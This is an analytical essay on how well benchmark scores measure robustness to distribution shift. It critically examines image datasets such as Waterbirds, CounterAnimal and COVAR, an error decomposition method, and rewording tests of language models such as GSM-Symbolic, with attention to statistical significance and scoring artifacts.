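It is less clear how well the scores reflect performance in practical use. Cameras will rarely produce a luminance checkerboard, for example. Li and colleagues present the distortions as a stand-in for unexpected inputs in general, which assumes that a network good at one strange input will be good at others. Their own results give reason to doubt this, since EVA-G was far better than people on geometric shapes but worse than people on mosaics. Across 40 networks, the rankings on LAION-C and ImageNet-C had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, which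 means that about 83% of pairs of networks came in the same order on both. LAION-C therefore changes some comparisons, but ImageNet-C still has some use for ranking networks. Neither result shows how well LAION-C predicts accuracy in a new natural setting.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are both 2024 models, so their results are a poor guide to current systems. GPT-4o also did much worse on some natural images in *OODBench*, scoring 86.7% on familiar data but 74.9% and 58.9% on two sets classed as unfamiliar. Guessing scores about 50% on this task. The unfamiliar images may simply have been harder, as with LAION-C.

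### If use will look like the web

Suppose a company wants to sort the pictures that people post online, including drawings. A network trained on web data has already seen many drawings, so ImageNet-R no longer measures how well it generalises to an unfamiliar kind of image, and its score is closer to an in-distribution score. A high score is still useful evidence for this company, because the network will be sorting the kinds of images it was trained on.

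Duplicates are still a problem for the company, because a network can do well on a copied sketch without doing as well on a new one. But removing every close match, as Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues did, may make the estimate too low for this purpose, because new sketches from the web will often resemble older ones too. The company would do better to remove copies of the test images from the training data and keep images that are merely similar.

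Familiarity matters much more if the company plans to use the network on something the web rarely shows, such as images from a new kind of industrial sensor. CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on drawings when it was trained without them, so a high score on drawings doesn't show that a network can cope with any change of style. Similarly, CLIP read computer-rendered text well, which is common on the web, but it was less accurate on the handwritten digits in MNIST than logistic regression on raw pixels.

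## Can a drop in accuracy show why a network fails?

Researchers could trace much of CLIP's success on drawings to its training data because they changed the data themselves. Most shift tests give only two scores, and the tester has to infer the cause of a drop from the intended difference between the two test sets. Waterbirds and CounterAnimal both test whether networks rely on backgrounds, but a drop on Waterbirds is much better evidence that they do, because its makers controlled which background each bird got.

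### Birds pasted onto land and water

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The network must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. *ExMap* (2024) describes the backgrounds as oceans and lakes or bamboo and broadleaf forests.

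The pictures fall into four groups, since each shows either a waterbird or a landbird on a background of either water or land. In the training set, most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land, so a network could misclassify every such picture and lose only about 1.2 points of in-distribution accuracy.

Worst-group accuracy here is the lowest of the four groups' accuracies. Accuracy on any mix of the groups is a weighted average of the four, so it cannot fall below the worst-group accuracy as long as the pictures within each group stay similar. Average accuracy over all pictures depends on the mix, which differs even between Waterbirds' training and test sets, as *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) points out.

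Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in several ways:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Plain, with a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Minimising the worst group's error, with the same penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |

The averages differ by less than two points and the worst-group accuracies by 63.

A low worst-group accuracy does not by itself show that the background is to blame, because one kind of bird may be harder to recognise. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives CLIP's accuracy in all four groups:

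| | On water | On land |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

Even on water backgrounds, CLIP does worse on waterbirds than on landbirds. The difference within each row shows the effect of the background. Accuracy is 18.2 points lower for waterbirds and 8.6 points lower for landbirds when the background is unusual for the bird.

In ordinary photographs, a gull at sea and a gull on a lawn also differ in pose, distance and light. Pasting birds onto backgrounds breaks these links, because the dataset's makers decide where each bird goes. Birds of one kind should then differ between the two backgrounds only by chance, so a large difference in accuracy has to come from the background or the pasting. Any visible edges left by pasting occur on both backgrounds. Each kind of bird does better on its usual background, whereas a background that was simply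 harder would lower accuracy for both kinds. This is good evidence that the background causes the drop in accuracy on pasted pictures, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a network would lose on real photographs of birds in unusual places.

### Animals photographed in unusual places

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a set of real photographs that tests for shortcuts CLIP might have learned from web data. The team downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs per animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They removed unclear pictures by hand and labelled each background, for example as snow, grass, water or sky.

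They then ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, on all the photographs. They kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the background on which the model did best in the easy group, and those with the background on which it did worst in the hard group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

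All 21 CLIP models in the study did worse on the hard group. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/32, used to choose the groups | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp, a filtered web collection | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

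Wang and colleagues treated the drop in accuracy as a measure of how much a model relies on backgrounds. They concluded that CLIP is not always more robust than networks trained on ImageNet, because the ImageNet networks had smaller drops.

That comparison favours the ImageNet networks, because Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to choose the groups. As with ImageNet-A, the model used for selection did especially badly, with the largest drop of all 21 models. The test was meant to target CLIP's weaknesses, so it is a reasonable way to find them but not to rank CLIP against other networks. A set chosen using an ImageNet network might give the opposite result.

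Some animals may also have passed the 5% threshold by chance. Each animal has about 130 hard and 160 easy photographs on average. At accuracies around 65%, the difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of more than five points, and the researchers compared the best and worst of several backgrounds, which makes a large chance difference more likely. An average drop of 30 points is much too large to be chance alone, and other models' accuracy dropped too, so the effect wasn't specific to the first model. But every model would do worse on the hard photographs if they happened to show the animals less clearly.

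Animals also behave differently in different places, so their poses vary systematically with the background. The easy vulture images show birds in the sky, and the hard ones show birds in trees. Presumably the birds in the sky are mostly flying with their wings spread, and the birds in trees are mostly perched. CLIP's accuracy on vultures fell by 46 points from the easy images to the hard ones, but nobody tested the same perched vultures against a sky background, so we don't know how much of the drop was due to the background.

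### What CLIP was looking at

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) examined the errors themselves. Their method divides a picture into regions with similar content and prevents CLIP from using one region at a time. A region's importance is the fall in similarity between the picture and a caption when that region is removed, divided by the sum of these falls over all regions.

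For each wrong answer, they computed which regions of the image had supported it. A second program outlined the animal, and they counted the error as background-driven if those regions lay mainly outside the outline. For the other errors, they asked GPT-4o whether the wrong class looks like the right one.

CLIP's ViT-B/16 model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background accounted for 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group. Across both groups, 60.4% of errors came from confusing similar categories, such as calling a jaguar a cheetah. Agarwal and colleagues also point to differences in pose and scale between the groups, such as flamingos in contrasting poses.

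The background percentages are shares of the errors, so they slightly understate the change. As a share of all photographs, errors due to background rose from 2.0% (0.321 × 6.23%) to 3.4% (0.466 × 7.26%). This 1.4-point rise is about a tenth of the 14.5-point rise in the overall error rate.

The background may have caused more than a tenth of the drop, because an analysis of errors alone misses the help that CLIP gets from usual backgrounds. Suppose CLIP cannot tell a polar bear from a brown bear by shape, but answers "polar bear" when there is snow. Shown a polar bear on grass, it answers "brown bear". The regions that support this wrong answer are on the bear, so the method counts the error as a confusion between similar animals, even though CLIP would have been right if the same bear had stood on snow. Agarwal and colleagues give an example of a correct answer that depended on the background,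 a water ouzel that CLIP recognised from the surrounding water.

### Removing the background

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) removed the background from the pictures in both groups. They used a segmentation model, which outlines the objects in a picture, to find the animal. They then replaced everything outside the animal with grey, cropped the picture around it and enlarged the result. If the background caused the whole gap between the two groups, the gap should disappear.

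The accuracy gap between the easy photographs and the rest shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5 for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. It hardly changed for the other two models, staying at around 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and around 6 for a ViT-H/14 trained on another filtered collection. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the easy photographs may simply be easier by about 8 to 10 points.

The same treatment raised the ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 83.6% to 96.0%. Since the method can evidently correct a problem with backgrounds, the gap that remains on CounterAnimal is stronger evidence of some other cause.

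The researchers used the correct label to decide which outlined object was the animal, but this made little difference. The gap was 8.5 points with the label and 8.8 without it. They also tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the outline as an extra input, and its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still receives the background.

Cropping also makes all the animals fill the frame, so some of the 6.5 points (43%) by which the ViT-L/14's gap shrank may be due to the animals' size rather than the background. The background therefore probably explains a substantial part of this model's CounterAnimal drop, but less than half.

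The results on Waterbirds show that CLIP uses backgrounds. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) also found this in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*. They had people judge which visual features belong to an object and which merely occur with it, then added noise to chosen regions of the images. CLIP was highly sensitive to the features that merely occur with objects. The reanalyses of CounterAnimal undermine only the use of its accuracy drop to measure how much CLIP relies on backgrounds.

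Researchers still use drops in accuracy to infer why a network fails. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trains networks on pasted birds to ignore backgrounds and then tests them on CounterAnimal. A higher score on CounterAnimal's hard group could mean that the networks rely less on backgrounds or that they are better at telling similar animals apart. Comparing them with a network trained on the same pictures in the ordinary way rules out the training pictures as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out that the networks got better at telling similar animals apart.

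### COVAR: the same object in twenty places

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) include CounterAnimal in *SWORDBENCH*, which compares ways of removing a bias from a network. But they judge whether the bias is gone only on pictures made in pairs, one with the feature and one without, because natural photographs don't come in such pairs.

Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR on the same principle. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet categories and used an image-editing model to put each object in front of 20 backgrounds, including a desert, a living room and a railway track. This gave 33,000 pictures. They then made 11 more versions of each picture by changing the object's size or viewpoint, or by flipping, rotating, shifting or cropping the picture, which brought the total to 396,000.

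CLIP's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 points less accurate with the backgrounds changed than on the original photographs, but the drop varied greatly by category. Accuracy hardly fell for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but it fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. Most categories, though not all, behaved similarly in other CLIP models. Accuracy on barn spiders fell by about 20% in the ViT-B/16 and 80% in the ViT-B/32. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) had found similar agreement among 89 models on ImageNet, where the gaps for individual categories had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. The average drop is therefore a poor guide to how well a network will recognise a particular category, such as slugs.

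The share of errors that Agarwal and colleagues traced to the background was 15.6% on the edited pictures, compared with 6.7% on CounterAnimal. Changes of size and viewpoint did more damage than the other alterations:

| Version of the COVAR pictures | Accuracy | Share of errors traced to background | The same, as a share of all pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New background | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
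| New background and viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 12.4% |
| New background and smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% | 25.4% |

Agarwal and colleagues infer that changing the viewpoint does not make CLIP rely more on backgrounds, because the share of errors traced to the background stayed stable (second row). But CLIP made many more errors overall, so the number traced to the background still rose by about two thirds.

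COVAR gives much better control than CounterAnimal, but it compares edited pictures with unedited photographs, so the drop of 23.78 points includes any damage from the editing as well as the background's effect. The editing model may blur an object, change its details or light it in a way that doesn't fit the scene. A fairer baseline would be the same object edited onto another background of its usual kind, such as a zebra moved from one savanna to another. The categories with almost no drop show that editing doesn't always do harm, but it could still harm pictures of slugs more than pictures of warplanes. Other programs generated the new viewpoints and the surroundings of the smaller objects. An object shrunk by a factor of up to eight may also be hard for anyone to recognise.

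The method for tracing errors can also go wrong. Agarwal and colleagues checked that hiding the regions it ranks highest lowers CLIP's accuracy faster than hiding those chosen by other methods. This shows that the regions matter to CLIP, but not that the method sorts errors correctly into two kinds. The foreground outlines agreed closely with human ones on ImageNet, but they are designed to include other objects in the foreground, such as a bucket next to an animal. If CLIP relies on the bucket, the error counts as foreground-driven, although the bucket is as much a shortcut as a beach would be. The two kinds also don't cover every cause. *From What to How* (2025) found more than 220 failure cases in CLIP, some caused by writing in the picture or by class names with two meanings, such as "crane".

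Even if the background causes a network's failures, the network shouldn't necessarily ignore it. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* that the surroundings are often real evidence, for example when something partly hides the animal. In their experiments, classifying only the cropped object helped when backgrounds were unusual but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. They therefore make one prediction from the crop and another from the whole picture, and use whichever is more confident after weighting by how clearly the crop shows an object.

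### Changed inputs or a changed relation

*CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification* (2026) points out that a benchmark score rarely shows whether to build a better model, collect more data or change the benchmark. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) addresses the first two options with a statistical method. The method splits the rise in error into a part due to a change in the inputs, P(X), and a part due to a change in the relation between inputs and labels, P(Y|X). It doesn't look for a particular feature, such as the background.

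Let P be the training distribution and Q the new one. Let R_P(x) be the network's error rate on inputs of kind x under P, and R_Q(x) the same under Q. The two can be compared only on inputs that occur in both, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Write E_D[R] for the average of R over inputs drawn from D. Then

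E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation always holds. The first bracket measures the effect of changing the inputs from P to S under the old relation. The second measures the effect of changing the relation while the inputs stay at S. The third measures the effect of changing the inputs from S to Q under the new relation.

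Here is an invented case with two kinds of scan:

| | Routine scans | Emergency scans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share at the old hospital | 80% | 20% |
| Share at the new hospital | 20% | 80% |
| Error rate at the old hospital | 5% | 20% |
| Error rate at the new hospital | 10% | 30% |

The overall error rate is 8% at the old hospital and 26% at the new one, a rise of 18 points. For both routine and emergency scans, p·q/(p+q) is 0.16, so the shared distribution is half routine and half emergency. On this mix, the error rate is 12.5% with the old hospital's rates and 20% with the new one's. The error rate therefore rises by 4.5 points when the mix changes from the old hospital's to the shared one, by 7.5 points when the old hospital's rates are replaced with the new one's, and by 6 points when the mix changes from the shared one to the new hospital's. Changed inputs account for the first and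 third steps, 10.5 points in total, and the changed relation accounts for the other 7.5.

Each part has a different remedy. If the first bracket is large, the training data already include the difficult inputs with suitable labels, so giving them more weight in training may be enough. If the second is large, giving old data more weight won't help, because similar scans now have different labels. The developer needs labels from the new hospital, or an additional input that explains why the labels differ. If the third is large, the new data contain many inputs that were rare or absent in training, and the developer needs more examples of them.

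Cai and colleagues tested this on census data, using a model that predicts whether someone has a job. In one case, they trained it on data from West Virginia that left out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The relation had appeared to change because an important input was missing.

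In two other cases, the training data had too many people aged 25 or under. When it had nobody over 25, most of the drop fell in the third bracket, and training on new data from all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When older people were merely under-represented, the first bracket was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The researchers knew which answer was right because they had built these shifts, but a developer with an unexplained drop would still have to guess that the missing input was education.

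To estimate the split, one trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and gives most weight to the inputs it cannot easily classify. This requires some labelled data from the new source, but less than training a new model would. The old and new inputs must also overlap. If x stands for the animal and its background together, CounterAnimal has no overlap, because no animal has the same background in both groups. The shared distribution is therefore empty, and the method cannot separate the effect of the background from that of the photographs. Waterbirds does have overlap, because its training and test data both contain all four combinations of bird type and background.

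For images, Cai and colleagues replaced the raw input with the network's internal features, so the split depends on those features. They used it on satellite images to study DANN, a training method that makes the features of old and new images hard to tell apart. Compared with plain training, DANN reduced the loss from changed inputs but increased the loss from a changed relation between features and labels, and was no more accurate on the new images. It had made the features of the two sets more alike without making the same features indicate the same labels in both.

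The split is also an average over all inputs, so it can hide a subgroup whose accuracy fell for a different reason. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues search for subgroups with an unacceptably large drop in performance, then test whether a shift in particular variables can explain it. In their experiments on real data, the method suggested remedies aimed at the affected subgroups, and these remedies reduced the drop.

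## What do rewording tests show about language models?

A drop in accuracy is easier to explain when the tester controls exactly what changed, as with the birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. This is easy to do with text, because a short program can replace one name or number in a question and leave the rest alone. Researchers have often run these rewording tests on language models, the systems behind chatbots, and some have drawn broad conclusions about whether the models can reason.

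Take a school problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many kiwis does Oliver have? The answer is 190. A tester can vary this in several ways:

| Change | Example | Effect on difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Oliver becomes Maya | Almost none |
| Wording | "What is Oliver's total?" | Small, if the meaning stays the same |
| Format | "Question:" instead of "Q:" | None for a person |
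| Numbers | 347 and 586 instead of 44 and 58 | Harder sums |
| Extra condition | Oliver gives away a quarter of them | At least one more step |
| Irrelevant sentence | Five of them were smaller than average | The reader must decide whether it matters |

Changing a question's numbers or adding conditions usually changes the correct answer, so the tester checks whether the model answers both versions correctly, not whether its answer stayed the same. This comparison is fair only if the new version is no harder than the old one.

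Computer code allows stricter control, because the rules of a programming language can guarantee that two versions do the same thing. Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, reviewed 45 papers that use changes that preserve what the code does. One example comes from chip design, where engineers write assertions, precise statements of what a circuit must do. Aditi (2026), in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, asked two small models to write assertions for 40 pieces of chip code, then replaced all the variable names with neutral ones such as "id_000".

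One of the models, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, improved from 53.9% to 63.7% on the 295 behaviours it had to describe. It correctly described 60 behaviours that it had originally got wrong, but it also made mistakes on 31 of the 159 it had originally got right. Its result changed for almost a third of the behaviours, although its overall accuracy rose by only about ten points. Adding redundant brackets, which also doesn't change the logic, lowered the other model's accuracy from 69.8% to 58.6%.

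### GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known rewording test of a language model's reasoning. It builds on GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school maths problems that need only basic arithmetic. Models scored well on GSM8K, but many had probably seen some of the test problems in training.

The team turned 100 of the problems into templates by marking the names and numbers as variables. They gave each variable a range and added conditions, such as that a division must give a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each template, which made 50 new sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in each prompt. The table shows six of the models.

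| Model | 100 original problems | New versions | New versions with an irrelevant statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Most models did worse on the new versions. Changing only the names had little effect on the average score, but changing the numbers lowered it more. Scores also varied between the 50 sets, and Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models could not reason logically and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

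The drop on the new versions would be weak support for this even if it were large, because contamination, which the team also suggested, raises the score on the original problems. A model that reasons well but has memorised a few of the originals would also show a drop.

### How much of the drop is chance?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that scores on sets of 100 questions vary by chance. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(100p(1−p)), which is 4 for p = 0.8. The best and worst of 50 such sets would typically be about 18 points apart, so Gemma2-9B's scores varied less than this calculation predicts.

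They probably varied less because all the sets use the same 100 templates. If p_t is the model's chance of solving a random version of template t, the variance of its score on a set is the sum of p_t(1−p_t) over the templates. Templates that the model always or never solves add nothing, and no template adds more than 0.25. Gemma2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of 2.99, or a variance of about 9, which requires at least 36 templates that it solves only sometimes. Some variation between sets is therefore expected, but it means the model solves some versions of a problem and fails others. It doesn't show whether the failures come from poor reasoning or slips in arithmetic.

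Whether the average drop is more than chance depends on what one treats as uncertain. Gemma2-9B lost 7.9 points, and three calculations give very different results:

| Treated as uncertain | Standard error | Drop in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the average over the 50 new sets | 0.4 points | 18.7 |
| The original score too, with the same templates in both | 3.0 points | 2.6 |
| Both scores, as if the problems were unrelated | 4.1 points | 1.9 |

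A difference of about two standard errors is conventionally considered statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test like the one in the top row, which treats the original score as exact. But that score comes from a single set of 100 questions and would probably have differed if the problems had used other numbers. Ivanova and colleagues used a test closer to the one in the bottom row, which ignores the shared templates and so can miss real drops. They found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference.

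Two of those four significant results look doubtful for another reason. In the published scores, Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned variant have the same average and standard deviation on the new versions of the questions, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The same is true of the two Llama3-8B models. Someone probably entered one model's results for both in each pair.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models. They used a statistical model that gives each template its own baseline difficulty, so their analysis is closest to the middle row. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change in accuracy before correcting for the 20 tests. About one would do so by chance if no model's accuracy had really changed.

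The other 12 models may still have become less accurate. With a standard error of three points, a test would miss a real drop of five points about 60% of the time. There is also some evidence of an overall drop. When Ivanova and colleagues tested the largest model from each of seven families together, the decline was just significant (p = 0.047). With the smallest model from each family, it was not quite significant (p = 0.078).

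In a reply later added to their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, but they did not think extensive statistical testing would add much to their main point.

### Harder sums and longer problems

The new versions also seem to have contained harder arithmetic. One published template, about a child's toys, draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it could never produce the original problem, which has 62 toys in total. Ivanova and colleagues measured how accurately two models added numbers of different lengths, and used this to estimate how often they would get all three of the problem's sums right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 86.6% with numbers close to the original and 82.1% with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point difference is not far from the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B-instruct,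 which had no overall drop, the difference was only 0.8 points.

That is only one template, but Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and found that those in the new set were systematically larger. Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that their ranges stayed close to the originals and within what models could add reliably. Długosz and colleagues then added number size to their analysis, measured as the sum of log₁₀(n) over the numbers n in a question, which grows by one for each extra digit. After this change, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

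They also asked the eight models to write a short program for each problem and let a computer do the arithmetic. Phi-2's drop disappeared, although it had persisted when the researchers only reworded the worked examples in the prompt. This suggests that Phi-2 set up the new problems about as well as the old ones and then miscalculated. Larger numbers did not explain the drop for Gemma2-9B and Mathstral, which is trained for maths. The researchers' best explanation was that these models relied on patterns from their training data. Even for these two, the drop was significant only with the original prompt.

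Mirzadeh and colleagues also made problems longer by adding conditions. In one problem, the task is to find the price of a 60-minute phone call when the per-minute rate drops after ten minutes. A longer version adds a second rate drop, and the longest also adds a discount for large bills. Gemma2-9B-it's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one added condition and to 41.8% with two.

Ivanova and colleagues pointed out that arithmetic errors accumulate as a problem gets longer. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the model gets three steps right 86% of the time and five steps right 77% of the time. But if this were the full explanation, conditions that added the same number of steps would multiply accuracy by the same factor. Adding one condition multiplied Gemma2-9B-it's accuracy by 0.86, and adding a second multiplied it by a further 0.61. Either the second condition added more steps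 than the first, or the model made more errors per step in longer problems. o1-preview's accuracy didn't decline, at 92.7% on the standard versions and 94.0% with two added conditions.

### Five small kiwis

The drop with irrelevant statements is much too large to be due to chance, and it was also significant for all 25 models in Ivanova and colleagues' analysis. The irrelevant statement in the kiwi problem is that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

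Small kiwis are still kiwis, so this is a mistake. Other added statements are less clearly irrelevant. One problem is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably wonder why the donation is there. School problems rarely include irrelevant facts, so a model may use an added fact because the facts in such problems usually matter.

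*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions containing irrelevant statements, so Opus 4.6 wrote new statements for 945 problems. Another model, GPT-5.5, judged whether each statement was irrelevant and accepted only 117. One rejected statement was that a player's three baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which plausibly changes the score. On all 945 problems, accuracy fell by a similar amount to the 2024 result. On the 117, it fell by between zero and two points, which could have been chance.

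The 2024 result therefore describes these newer models poorly, at least for school maths. The explanation is less certain, because only AI systems judged the statements. If GPT-5.5 tends to call a statement ambiguous when it would confuse a language model, the filter removes the problems that models get wrong, and the drop would disappear even if people found most of the rejected statements harmless. The study's two AI judges also disagreed a lot (the other one accepted 36% of the statements), but the drop was close to zero with either selection. A panel of people could settle this by solving the same problems with and without the added statements.

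### When the scoring creates the inconsistency

Early studies of prompt wording found even larger effects from seemingly trivial changes. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied details such as spacing, separators and capital letters. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on the same task differed by up to 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats.

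But a scoring program can also make a consistent model look inconsistent. Suppose the program takes the last number in a reply as the answer, a common rule in tests on school maths. Asked the original kiwi problem, a model replies, "Oliver has 190 kiwis." Asked the version with the irrelevant statement, it replies, "Oliver has 190 kiwis, including the 5 small ones." Both replies are right, but the program reads the second answer as 5. It records an error and a changed answer because the model mentioned the added statement. Prompts with worked examples make this less likely, because they usually show the model how to end its reply.

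Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how much the scoring method affects results. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 versions of the instructions for each. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method calculates how likely the model is to continue the prompt with each option and takes the most likely one as the model's answer, without reading a reply. This can go wrong if the model would have started its reply differently, such as with "The answer is". The researchers compared this method with an AI judge that read each reply and decided whether it matched the correct answer.

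On school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the traditional method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the AI judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also reports a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and may be a misprint for 1.7.) The ranking of four open models also became much more stable across instructions, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

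An AI judge isn't always necessary. For a set of harder maths problems, the traditional method used software that recognises equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely a product of the scoring. That is well supported for average accuracy, but individual answers were less stable. People checked the replies to 50 questions from each of the six sets. For 27% of these questions, the model was right under some of the 12 versions of the instructions and wrong under others. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. The exact instructions therefore matter less for comparing models on a benchmark than for getting a correct answer to a single question.

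*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people gave the same answer to reworded questions about values roughly 85% of the time, while eight of nine language models did so every time. Many researchers hope to use models in place of survey respondents, and for that purpose a perfectly consistent model is less realistic than one that sometimes changes its answer. For maths problems, which have correct answers, testers want a model that is both consistent and right.

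### Being right every time

Current models make few errors on easy questions, so testers have begun to measure whether a model gets the same easy question right every time. Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this. It has 544 text or image questions that people find easy. An example from Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

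The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the question.

Some fall is inevitable, because a stricter rule gives a model more chances to fail. If each answer is right with probability p and errors are independent, the chance that k answers are all right is pᵏ:

| Accuracy on one try | 2 answers | 3 answers | 5 answers | 8 answers |
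| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96% | 92% | 88% | 82% | 72% |
| 97% | 94% | 91% | 86% | 78% |
| 98% | 96% | 94% | 90% | 85% |

A model with 97% accuracy would therefore score 86% with five independent answers per question, even if rewording made the questions no harder for it. If it always failed the same 3% of questions, it would still score 97% however many answers it gave. A score of 86% with more than five answers would mean that errors cluster on certain questions. With four or fewer, the variants would have to be harder than the originals, because if each of four answers is right 97% of the time, all four are right at least 88% of the time.

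In any of these cases, the failures matter to users. If repeats and variants are as easy as the originals, a fall from 97% to 86% means the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong on at least 11% of the questions, most of which a single test would count as solved.

Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the 86% does not estimate reliability in everyday use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Much of the inconsistency therefore probably comes from misreading images, which a text-only rewording test would miss.

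### How real prompts change

In all these tests, someone rewrites a question on purpose, but real prompts change because new people start using a model or existing users want new things from it. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studied these natural shifts in WildChat, a collection of a million prompts from people who used OpenAI's models for free in exchange for sharing their data.

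The researchers grouped the English prompts by time, place, and type of user (how early someone had joined and how often they wrote). They then trained two copies of a small model on prompts and replies from different groups, such as one copy on users in Tokyo and the other on users in California. Both copies answered 100 new prompts from California, and GPT-4o chose the better reply to each. The researchers repeated this for 192 combinations of groups and three base models.

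The copy trained on the other group lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the groups were different types of user. The paper describes this as a large drop in performance, but the percentages measure how often the copy lost, not how much worse its replies were. A copy whose replies were always slightly worse would lose every comparison. The comparisons also don't show whether the losing replies were good enough for the people who had asked.

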